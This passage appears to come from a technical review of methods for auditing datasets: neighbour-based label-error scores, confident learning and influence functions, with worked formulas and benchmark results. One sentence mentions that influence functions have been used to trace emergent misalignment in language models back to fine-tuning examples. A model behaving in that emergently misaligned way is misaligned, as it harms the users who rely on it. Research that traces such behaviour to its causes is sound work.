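*LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods of this kind. Deep k-NN scores each example by how much its neighbours' labels disagree with its own. SimiFeat uses the neighbours' labels either to take a vote on each example or to rank the examples. Neither method needs a classifier trained on the dataset. One test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with labels from human annotators, 40% of which were wrong. Deep k-NN detected the wrong labels with an AUROC of 98%, and SimiFeat with an AUROC of 91%.

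Counting labels doesn't work for captions, because two correct captions for similar images rarely have the same words. LEMoN, the method Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues propose, measures distances between captions instead. One of their examples is a photograph of a train with the caption "This is a plane from the front view". LEMoN uses CLIP to make three comparisons:

1. It measures the distance between the photograph and its caption.
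2. It finds the photographs most similar to this one and measures how far their captions are from "This is a plane from the front view".
3. It finds the captions most similar to this one and measures how far their photographs, presumably of planes, are from the photograph of the train.

The suspicion score is a weighted sum of the three. For a photograph x with caption y, the second part is

(1/k) Σⱼ d(y, yⱼ) · exp(−τ₁ d(x, xⱼ)) · exp(−τ₂ d(xⱼ, yⱼ))

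where xⱼ is the j-th most similar photograph and yⱼ is its caption. The first exponential gives less weight to photographs that aren't very similar. The second gives less weight to neighbours that may have the wrong caption themselves. With the default τ₂ = 5, a neighbour whose caption is 0.2 further from its photograph than another's counts only 37% as much.

The neighbours help LEMoN less than you might expect from its design. The researchers planted wrong captions in four datasets and compared the full method with using only the distance between a photograph and its own caption.

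| Dataset | Photograph-to-caption distance alone | LEMoN, default settings | LEMoN, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k (photographs) | 94.8% | 93.6% | 94.5% |
| MS COCO (photographs) | 93.8% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| MM-IMDb (film posters) | 85.1% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 64.1% | 66.3% | 70.4% |

These are AUROC scores. With the default settings, LEMoN did better only on the X-rays. Tuning it to beat those settings takes about 100 to 500 examples that someone has already checked.

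LEMoN did better than the photograph-to-caption distance in a test on natural errors. The researchers took the 200 items each method ranked as most suspicious in each of four datasets and checked them without knowing which method had chosen them. In CIFAR-10, 10% of LEMoN's choices were wrong labels, compared with 5.5% for the photograph-to-caption distance. The figures were 20.5% and 11% in CIFAR-100, and 41% and 32.5% in Flickr30k. Still, at least 59% of LEMoN's choices were false alarms. LEMoN's AUROC had been 98% on the human annotators' labels for CIFAR-10, but 40% of those labels were wrong. The original labels contain far fewer mistakes, so more of the items ranked as most suspicious are correctly labeled.

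### Should the encoder come from the dataset itself?

SelfClean's results on STL-10 are mixed. Of the two encoders trained without labels, the one trained on STL-10 was far better at finding near duplicates, while the one trained on ImageNet was far better at finding label errors. Finding a wrong label depends on features that capture what cats and ships generally look like, and ImageNet has over a million images to learn them from, while the researchers used 5,000 from STL-10. STL-10's images also came from ImageNet, which may have helped the ImageNet encoder.

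That advantage almost disappears on images that look nothing like ImageNet's. On DDI's skin photographs, an encoder trained on those 656 images scored 34.8% for label errors, against 36.7% for the ImageNet encoder. It was still well ahead on near duplicates, with 47.4% against 28.8%.

The encoder's design matters about as much as its training data. When Gröger and colleagues replaced their small Vision Transformer with ResNet-50, an older and larger type of network, and trained it on STL-10, the score for label errors rose from 24.8% to 69.1%. But the scores fell from 47.1% to 25.1% for near duplicates and from 27.4% to 4.1% for off-topic examples.

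Islam and Fleischer's X-ray maps seem to favour general encoders, because the corrupted images stayed together with ImageNet encoders and scattered when the same designs were trained on chest X-rays. But training for a medical task can teach an encoder to ignore damage to the file, so this result may not apply to SelfClean, which trains without labels. SelfClean's own X-ray test compared three encoders trained without labels, and its scores for planted off-topic images differed little: 23% with an encoder trained on the dataset, 29% with one trained on ImageNet and 31% with one trained on CheXpert.

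In *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio*, Gonzalez-Jimenez, Gröger and colleagues (2025) applied SelfClean's three rankings to audio without changing them. They planted faults in 5% of ESC-50, a set of 2,000 five-second clips of sounds such as rain and animal calls, and compared encoders by average precision.

| Encoder | Off-topic examples | Near duplicates | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
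| CLMR, trained on ESC-50 itself | 3.1% | 40.0% | 58.6% |
| BEATs, trained on general audio | 25.3% | 60.6% | 92.7% |
| M2D, trained on general audio | 7.4% | 60.6% | 97.0% |

The general encoders did better than CLMR on every fault. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since CLMR is also an older design, but training BEATs further on ESC-50 brought little or no improvement either. The researchers think the dataset was too small to learn good representations from.

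BEATs was also tested on faults that occur naturally in datasets. In GTZAN, a music collection with well-documented duplicates, average precision for near duplicates was 98%. For recordings of membrane pumps it was only 12%, because a pump repeats the same sound, so separate recordings are hard to tell apart, as with the X-rays taken in a standard pose.

With more data, an encoder trained on the dataset itself can again outperform one trained on broader data. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on about 369,000 chest X-rays and reports, 40% of them mismatched. LEMoN's AUROC was 77% with this encoder and 70% with one trained on a broad range of medical images. With an encoder trained on clean reports from the same collection, it was 88%.

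An encoder trained on only 656 skin photographs detected near duplicates better than one trained on ImageNet, so dataset size isn't the only factor. An auditor working with a new kind of data could add known errors to it and see which encoder finds them.

### When the neighbours are misleading

Examples from a rare class look suspicious even if all their labels are correct. If a class has ten examples and a method checks 30 neighbours of each, at most nine of those neighbours can have the same label, so at least 70% will have a different one. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues warn that LEMoN may flag rare concepts, dialect phrases and images from minority groups, and that automatically deleting the flagged examples could bias models trained on the data.

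Gröger and colleagues looked for a similar bias in SelfClean's off-topic ranking. If darker skin made images look off-topic, images of darker skin would rank near the top. For each skin type in DDI and Fitzpatrick17k, the chance that an image from that group ranked above one from outside it was between 45% and 53%, close to the 50% expected without bias. In CheXpert, the same chance was 56% for women. They didn't run this check on the label ranking, where rare classes are a more direct problem.

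Wrong labels are also harder to detect when classes differ only in small details, because an encoder may place those classes on top of each other. On about 500 Fitzpatrick17k images with 10% of labels changed at random, SelfClean's AUROC was 81% when the images were labeled with three broad classes, 80% with nine and 69% with 104. Part of that drop is probably because the 104 classes average fewer than five images each. Deep k-NN's AUROC was 98% on CIFAR-10's ten classes but 72% on a dataset labeled by car model and year, though the two datasets also had different kinds of label errors.

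Wrong labels are hardest to detect when a group of neighbours shares the same one. If someone had labeled both the duck and its cropped copy "landbird", each would have a near-identical neighbour with the same label and would score about 1.00, the best possible score. Comparing each example with more neighbours helps only if the group is small. LEMoN's mathematical justification assumes that every example has the same share of mislabeled neighbours, which isn't true when mistakes cluster, as they do with labels from automatic rules. Clustered mistakes may be one reason SelfClean did so much worse on the natural label errors in *CleanPatrick* than on planted ones.

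Looking for near duplicates first can catch some of these cases. If two copies of an image have different labels, at least one label is wrong or the classes overlap. Gröger and colleagues found that many of the most obvious label errors were such pairs. If the copies have the same label, an auditor can set one aside before computing the label scores, so that a mislabeled image is no longer compared with a copy that has the same wrong label. The two chest X-rays labeled "finger" in MURA came from one patient and were probably each other's nearest neighbours. With one removed, the other's nearest image with the same label would be an X-ray of a real finger. Even then, its label score would be low only if an image with a different label, perhaps a shoulder X-ray that includes part of the chest, was closer.

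## How does confident learning find wrong labels?

Confident learning compares each label with a classifier's prediction, not with the labels of nearby examples. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out the algorithm in *Confident Learning* and released it as free software called cleanlab. The algorithm takes the recorded labels and the probability that a classifier gives to each class for each example. It works with any classifier that outputs these probabilities, so it can be used on photographs, product reviews or sound clips.

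### From predicted probabilities to an error rate

The classifier must not have trained on the examples it assesses, because a network that trains for long enough learns the wrong labels too. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with human labels, 40% of which were wrong. After two passes through the data, the network's loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 98%. After 40 passes, the network predicted 99% of the wrong labels, and the AUROC dropped to 76%.

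Northcutt and colleagues avoid this with cross-validation. They split the dataset into four parts, train a classifier on three of them and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every example has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on its label.

The next step is to decide how high a probability must be to count as confident. The method sets a threshold for each class j, equal to the average probability of j among the n_j examples labeled j:

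t_j = (1/n_j) Σ p(j | x)

An example's self-confidence is the probability the classifier gives its recorded label, and a class's threshold is the average self-confidence of the examples with that label. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs labeled "cat" and 100 labeled "dog", with thresholds of 0.80 for cats and 0.60 for dogs. A photograph labeled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.65 meets the dog threshold, so it counts as a likely dog. A photograph labeled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.70 meets neither threshold, so it isn't counted in either class, even though the classifier's best guess is "cat". This classifier usually gives cats high probabilities, so 0.70 is weak evidence. If an example meets several thresholds, it counts toward whichever of those classes has the highest probability.

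Counting the examples in this way produces a table that Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint. For the 200 photographs it might look like this:

| Recorded label | Confidently a cat | Confidently a dog | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (100) | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Dog (100) | 5 | 90 | 5 |

The method then scales each row up to the size of its class. The cat row has 80 confident examples out of 100, so the 10 likely dogs become 10 × 100/80 = 12.5 estimated errors. In the dog row, the 5 likely cats become 5 × 100/95 = 5.3. The total is 17.8 estimated errors among 200 photographs, or 8.9%. The scaling treats the uncounted photographs in each row as if they had the same mix of right and wrong labels as the counted ones. If the uncounted photographs have a higher share of errors, the estimate is too low.

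The method ranks examples for checking from the lowest margin to the highest. The margin is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class, so the photograph labeled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.65 has a margin of 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. An auditor can check the 15 photographs counted under a class other than their recorded label, or use the calibrated estimate to decide how far down the ranking to go.

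The table can also reveal badly defined classes. In ImageNet's training set, the method counted 645 images labeled "projectile" as likely missiles and 433 labeled "missile" as likely projectiles. So many errors in both directions suggest that the two classes overlap. The method also found many confusions between two classes that were both called "maillot". People checked a random sample of 500 flagged ImageNet images and found a real problem with 58% of them, counting overlapping classes and images that show two things as problems.

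### What the method assumes

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends on the true class and not on the individual example. A leopard may be more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the method assumes that every leopard photo is equally likely to be mislabeled "jaguar", whether it is sharp or blurred.

Under this assumption, Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every error exactly, even when the classifier's probabilities are imperfect. In their example, a dog labeled "fox" should have a dog probability of 0.9, and the dog threshold is 0.8. The classifier can underestimate that probability by almost 0.1 and still count the photograph as a dog. The proof also requires that examples of a class receive its label more often than examples of any other class do.

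The main test of confident learning used CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, with a fixed rate for each pair of classes, so it met the method's assumption by design. With 20% of labels wrong, the method found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of the examples it flagged were errors. Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy from about 79% to 91%. With 70% of labels wrong, the same cleaning raised accuracy only from about 28% to between 32% and 42%, because the classifier had too few correct labels to learn from.

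When the classifier makes a mistake, confident learning can flag a correct label as wrong. For Amazon reviews, the researchers used a simple classifier that averages word vectors, and it handled sarcasm badly. One customer gave a single star with the comment "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", and the method suggested a higher rating.

### Errors in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten popular benchmarks in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They showed each flagged example, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets, to five paid crowd workers, with the recorded label and the classifier's preferred label as options. If fewer than three workers accepted the recorded label, the researchers counted that label as an error.

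| Dataset | Flagged examples confirmed as errors | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 20% | 0.54% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 90% | 1.35% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 55% | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 75% | 10.12% |

Across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged examples. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, though Gröger and colleagues cite it as 3.4%.

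These rates are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged examples. To see what the method had missed, experts reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They judged 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones to be mislabeled. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, the true error rate would be close to 20%, and the method would have found less than a third of the errors. But the experts also counted images as mislabeled when both labels offered were right, and these made up more than half of the errors they found among unflagged images. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly belonged under the other label.

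Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it changed the ranking a lot on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a new label. On these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, although its accuracy rose from 20% on the original labels to 66% on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first as its accuracy rose from 7% to 82%. If such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 in overall accuracy on corrected labels.

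Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes more closely. The comparison may favour networks that make similar predictions to a ResNet-50, because they used a ResNet-50's predictions to choose which images to check. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but with only 18 corrected images.

### RVL-CDIP, where the classifier learned the errors

If classifiers learn systematic labeling mistakes, they are bad at detecting them. Larson and Leach (2026) tested this on a far larger scale in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying documents, has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, taken from tobacco companies' files that lawsuits made public. Its makers never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years checking every page,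 and the project lead reviewed all the pages they marked as wrong or doubtful.

Larson and Leach found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all pages, 5.2% fit none of the categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one and 1.5% fit several. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. These rates depend partly on how the new definitions separate the categories, and they admit that the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear.

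Many of the errors run in one direction. Of the 3,878 "letter" pages that received a new label, 3,253 were memos, while only 92 "memo" pages were letters. Other categories were confused in both directions, with 1,846 "invoice" pages that were budgets and 1,499 "budget" pages that were invoices.

Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven classifiers trained on the separate training pages. The review had marked 11.8% of the test labels as wrong or uncertain, but confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the classifier. It found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, and 40% to 57% of the pages it flagged were actually mislabeled. LayoutLMv3, which uses a page's text, layout and image, was the most accurate classifier, but confident learning found the fewest errors with it.

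Confident learning looks for examples that belong to another class, but it found only 11% to 26% of the pages that the review had moved to a different category, hardly better than its result on pages that fit no category. Its thresholds made it miss more errors, because flagging every page where the prediction differed from the label found 23.5% to 38.4% of them, with similar precision. The ranking was still of some use, since 35% to 40% of the 4,719 most suspicious pages had wrong labels, about three times the share in the whole test set.

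### Why held-out predictions don't solve this

RVL-CDIP contains 494 placeholder pages that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". They fit no category, but 375 of them are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set. Confident learning therefore has no basis for flagging the placeholders labeled "advertisement", and only the 11 test placeholders with other labels look suspicious.

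Cross-validation wouldn't help here. It stops a classifier from memorising the label of a particular page, but the same mistake appears in all four parts of the data, so the classifier learns it from the other three. A well-trained classifier's probabilities approach the shares of recorded labels among similar examples. If three quarters of the placeholders carry the label "advertisement", it will give that label a probability near 0.75. A better classifier or more data with the same errors would only bring the prediction closer to 0.75.

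Wrong labels can be hard to detect even when they are a minority. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Li and colleagues changed 60% of the labels at random, and confident learning still detected the wrong labels with an AUROC of 97%. When they instead moved 40% of each class's labels to one similar class, the AUROC was only 69%, even though these changes met the assumption that errors depend only on the class. In the first case, an ideal classifier gives the true class a probability of about 40% and each of the others less than 1%. In the second, it gives the true class 60% and the similar class 40%, so a modest error in the estimated probabilities can put the similar class first.

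In RVL-CDIP, identification codes on the pages also helped classifiers predict labels that the content didn't support. The parties stamped these codes on the pages during the lawsuits, and 92% of the pages have one. The codes reflect where a page came from in the archive, and a classifier that used only the codes was 69% accurate. Erasing them from the test pages lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by 12 to 18 points on pages that the review had marked as unsure, as fitting no category, or as fitting several, but by only 2 to 4 points on all other pages.

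More capable classifiers can repeat more of the wrong labels. On the 1,166 test pages that the review moved to another category, LayoutLMv3 predicted the original wrong label 75.8% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a simple classifier based on word counts. But the least accurate classifier isn't always the best at finding wrong labels. Of the eleven in the confident learning test, SqueezeNet was the least accurate and found only 16% of the wrong labels, while the more accurate VGG-16 found 23%.

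The same weakness affects any method that checks labels using a model trained on them. Larson and Leach name two other such methods: ranking examples by their loss, and ranking them by their margins during training. Neighbour-based label scores can use an encoder trained without the labels, but they also fail when most of an example's neighbours have the same wrong label.

A model that wasn't trained on the suspect labels can't have learned their errors. Larson and Leach tested several such models, including Jev, which received only the page image and the names of the 16 categories. Jev agreed with the recorded label on 72.1% of all test pages and on 79.0% of those with correct labels. These figures imply that it disagreed with about 80% of the wrong labels, far more than confident learning found. But it disagreed with 21% of the correct ones, so about two thirds of its roughly 11,000 disagreements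 would be false alarms.

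## How do influence functions trace errors to training examples?

Influence functions start from something a trained model does, such as a wrong prediction, and estimate how it would change if one training example had more or less weight. Distance scores and confident learning instead look for labels that conflict with other evidence. Removing an example and retraining the model would measure that example's effect directly, but testing every image in a set of 50,000 this way would take 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted an older statistical technique to estimate all of these effects from a single trained model in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

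### Deriving the formula

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ (its adjustable numbers) to minimize the average loss over n training examples, and θ̂ denotes the parameters that reach this minimum. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) gives the rate at which the loss on example z changes as each parameter increases from its value in θ̂. At θ̂, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, because otherwise a small change to the parameters could lower the average loss.

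Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε.

1. The gradients no longer cancel. The amount left over is ε∇L(z, θ̂).
2. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the average gradient by HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
3. At the new best parameters the two amounts cancel, so HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
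4. Any behaviour that depends on the parameters changes by its own gradient times Δ. If the behaviour is the loss on a test example z_test, the change per unit of extra weight is

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so an example has more influence when the other examples do little to constrain the parameters it affects. Every example starts with a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The estimated change in the test loss is then −I/n.

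### Dropping 14 from 1, 2, 3 and 14

Estimating a mean is the simplest case. The only parameter is θ, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 14, the best θ is their mean, 5. The gradient for 14 is 5 − 14 = −9 and H is 1, so extra weight on 14 raises the mean at a rate of 9 per unit. Removing 14 corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 2.25, to 2.75, but the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

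The estimate is too small because it is a first-order approximation, which extends the slope at the current weights in a straight line. The exact mean is 5 + 9ε/(1 + ε), which is very close to 5 + 9ε when ε is tiny, but here ε is −1/4. For a mean, the straight line captures 75% of the true change when one of four numbers is removed, 99.9% when one of a thousand is removed, and only 50% when half the data is removed. Influence estimates are therefore most reliable for single examples in large datasets.

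The formula can also overestimate the effect of removing an example. When the mean is 5, the loss on a test value of 2 is 4.5. The formula predicts that removing 14 will lower this loss by 6.75, to −2.25, which is impossible for a squared error. The loss actually falls by 4.5, to 0.

### Resemblance and effect

An influence function estimates how a training example affects a model, which can differ from what the example's neighbours on a representation map suggest. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found training images of 7s that made it worse at recognising a particular 7. They also studied a larger network that separated dogs from fish, and found that some of the most helpful training images for recognising one fish were photographs of dogs.

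Koh and Liang also used influence functions to explain a fault they had created in hospital records. Their dataset of 20,000 diabetic patients contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital within 30 days. They removed 20 of the 21 children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. A model trained on these records made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. Koh and Liang picked one of those children at random and computed the influence of every training record on the prediction. The four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential records. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have singled them out, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. All four children were correctly labeled, so a search for label errors would not have identified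 them either.

### Self-influence and wrong labels

Koh and Liang looked for label errors without a test set by measuring each example's influence on its own loss. This self-influence estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the model were trained without it. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 14, the estimated rises are 4, 2.25, 1 and 20.25. Mislabeled examples tend to score high because a model trained on the rest of the data is unlikely to predict their labels.

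Koh and Liang changed 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, then simulated a person checking emails one by one and correcting any wrong labels. Over 40 repeats, checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the changed labels sooner than checking those with the highest loss first or checking in random order. Unlike loss, self-influence includes H⁻¹, which reflects how much the other emails constrain the model.

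TracIn, a method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoids the Hessian. Each time training uses an example z, the parameters take a small step that also changes the loss on every other example. TracIn adds up these changes at a few saved checkpoints θ₁, θ₂ and so on:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

Here ηᵢ is the step size. A positive total means that training on z lowered the loss on z′. Garima and colleagues tested self-influence on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to the wrong class with the highest probability under a trained model. These errors are harder to detect than random ones. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for ordinary influence functions, which they computed only for the network's last layer. More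 than half of the images in that 20% still had correct labels.

The advantage over ordinary influence functions may be smaller on easier data. *f-INE* (2025) tested a newer method on handwritten digits with 20% of labels changed at random. The method scored about the same as TracIn and less than 4% better than influence functions.

*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) used TracIn to compare four ways of turning influence scores into a list of suspect examples. Self-influence was best at finding randomly changed labels. It did worse when few labels were wrong, and much worse when all the wrong labels were in one class. Adding up each example's influence on a set of clean examples did worst, because helpful and harmful effects cancelled out.

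None of the four could find the off-topic images when the researchers mixed pictures of clothing into a set of digits and gave them one of the digit labels. The model had learned to give the clothing that label with 100% accuracy. Removing one clothing picture probably changes little when many similar ones with the same label remain.

Near duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of two copies may have no effect, even though deleting both has a large one. The placeholder pages in RVL-CDIP should also be a hard case, because removing one page labeled "advertisement" from a group of several hundred would hardly change the prediction for that page. Self-influence therefore shares this weakness with neighbour scores and confident learning.

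### How the method reached language models

The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter. For a model with 810 million parameters, it would have about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, too many for any computer to store or invert.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) approximates the Hessian with a method called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. A further pass over the data corrects the estimated curvature in each direction.

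This made it possible for the first time to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues compared the estimates with a substitute for retraining, in which a penalty keeps the new model close to the trained one. They also studied smaller models than the assistant whose answers they were tracing. The patterns of influence varied so much with model size that they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant.

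The behaviour in the formula can be something other than a loss on a known answer. Researchers have since used influence functions to trace emergent misalignment to fine-tuning examples, and a variant called Concept Influence replaces the loss with a measure of a trait.

### How accurate are the estimates?

The derivation assumes that training reached an exact minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang dealt with this by adding a constant to the Hessian, and their predictions still had a correlation of 0.86 with the real changes. But their network had only 2,616 parameters, and they continued training it after each removal instead of retraining it from scratch. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises two further objections, that corrections like that constant change what the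 formula estimates, and that the true effect of removing one example can depend heavily on random factors in training, such as the order of the data.

Researchers usually test the accuracy of influence functions by removing many random subsets of the training data, retraining the model each time and comparing the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the predictions rank the changes perfectly and 0 means no relation. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Bergson*, a free software library for this kind of analysis, with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model.

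| Method | What it does | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Computes the exact influence through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and approximates each one | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Approximates the Hessian of the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses a cheaper Hessian approximation and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how the final loss depends on the weight of each example at each step. When they removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a larger language model, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%. Because MAGIC calculates the exact slope, this loss of accuracy comes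 from assuming a straight line, as in the example with 14.

MAGIC makes narrower predictions than the older methods. It predicts what would have happened in one particular training run, with the same starting parameters and data order. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over several runs to learn what usually happens. MAGIC also needs the intermediate states of training, so people who download a finished model can only apply it to their own fine-tuning.

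MAGIC's running time rises in proportion to the number of behaviours an auditor wants to explain, and each one takes about three to five times as long as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one processor, and EK-FAC was 20 to 100 times slower. But EK-FAC's running time hardly rises as test images are added.

This makes MAGIC a bad choice for self-influence, where every training example is also a test example. Running it on 50,000 images would take more compute than retraining the model without each image in turn. Treating the average loss on a set of trusted examples as one behaviour takes less compute. Quirke and colleagues did something similar with a language model they had fine-tuned on biology texts, using its score on a biosecurity test as the behaviour. When they removed the 10% of training tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential and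 retrained the model, the test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce the computation needed to trace many behaviours by tracing mixtures of them. For 500 test examples, they used 50 backward passes instead of MAGIC's 500. The correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.995 to 0.39 on a set of children's stories. With 100 passes, it was 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories. So accurate estimates for many individual predictions still take a lot of computation.

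### Do the top-ranked examples contain the cause?

An auditor needs an influence method to put the right examples at the top of a list, which is a different task from predicting the effect of random removals. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without any sentences that showed a certain grammar pattern or fact. If only the original model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have been responsible, so a good influence method should rank them highly.

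The results depended on the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, although BM25, a standard search method that matches words, reached 100%. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, the figure was at most 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France.

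Many of the misses were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". But an auditor who deleted the top ten sentences would often leave most of the direct evidence in place. The test also made the task easier by comparing influence on a correct sentence with influence on an incorrect one. For two of the four grammar patterns, the correct sentence alone was not enough. Even with models this small, repeating all the reported experiments would take about 730 hours of processor time.

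### A map built from influence scores

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) combines influence functions with a map. Its method, InfEmbed, looks for groups of test examples that a model gets wrong for the same reason, which the paper defines as being influenced by the same training examples.

InfEmbed groups test examples that the training data influences in similar ways. Listing every training example's influence on a test example would produce a list as long as the training set, so InfEmbed gives each example a vector of 100 numbers instead. It splits an approximate inverse Hessian (H⁻¹) into two matching factors and multiplies each example's gradient by one of them. The dot product of two examples' vectors gives the influence of one on the other, so training examples have similar influences on test examples with similar vectors. K-means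 then uses these vectors to sort the test examples into a chosen number of clusters.

The link to an ordinary representation map is clearest when only the network's last layer counts. Leaving out the Hessian, the influence between two examples is then

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

The first bracket compares the two examples' errors, where y is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other class, and p holds the predicted probabilities. The second compares their representations, x and x′. In the waterbird example, the sparrow and the mislabeled owl have similar representations, and their second bracket is 65. Suppose a classifier gives both a 90% probability of being landbirds. Their errors then point in opposite directions, so the first bracket is −0.18 and the product is −11.7. Training on the owl therefore makes the model worse at recognising the sparrow, and the influence map separates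 the two images even though they are neighbours on the representation map.

Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino, which groups CLIP representations while taking the model's errors into account. They tested both methods on models with planted faults. Each score is the share of a group's ten top-ranked examples that the planted fault had affected, with Domino's score in brackets.

| Data | Rare examples | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
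|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 65% (40%) | 55% (45%) | 67% (60%) |
| Medical images | 57% (39%) | 62% (60%) | 73% (58%) |
| Medical time series | 64% (60%) | 65% (55%) | 81% (90%) |

InfEmbed did better than Domino in eight of the nine comparisons. But Domino uses an outside encoder, so some of the difference may come from InfEmbed using the model being inspected. In a second test, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, while PlaneSpot, which uses the inspected model's own representations and confidence, found 85%. InfEmbed also had a higher false discovery rate, 15% against 7%.

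The researchers then looked for natural errors in an ImageNet classifier with 69% accuracy. Among 5,000 test images, InfEmbed found 25 clusters, totaling 954 images, on which the classifier's accuracy was only 34.9%. One cluster contained both vine snakes and analog clocks. The training images that raised this cluster's loss the most showed odometers and other dials, and the researchers concluded that the model was confusing snakes with the hands of a clock.

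In one cluster of 139 news articles, most were labeled "science/technology", but the model predicted "business" for nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues thought the labels might be wrong, since the articles were about companies and their technology. They did not have anyone check the labels, and articles like these could reasonably belong to either category.

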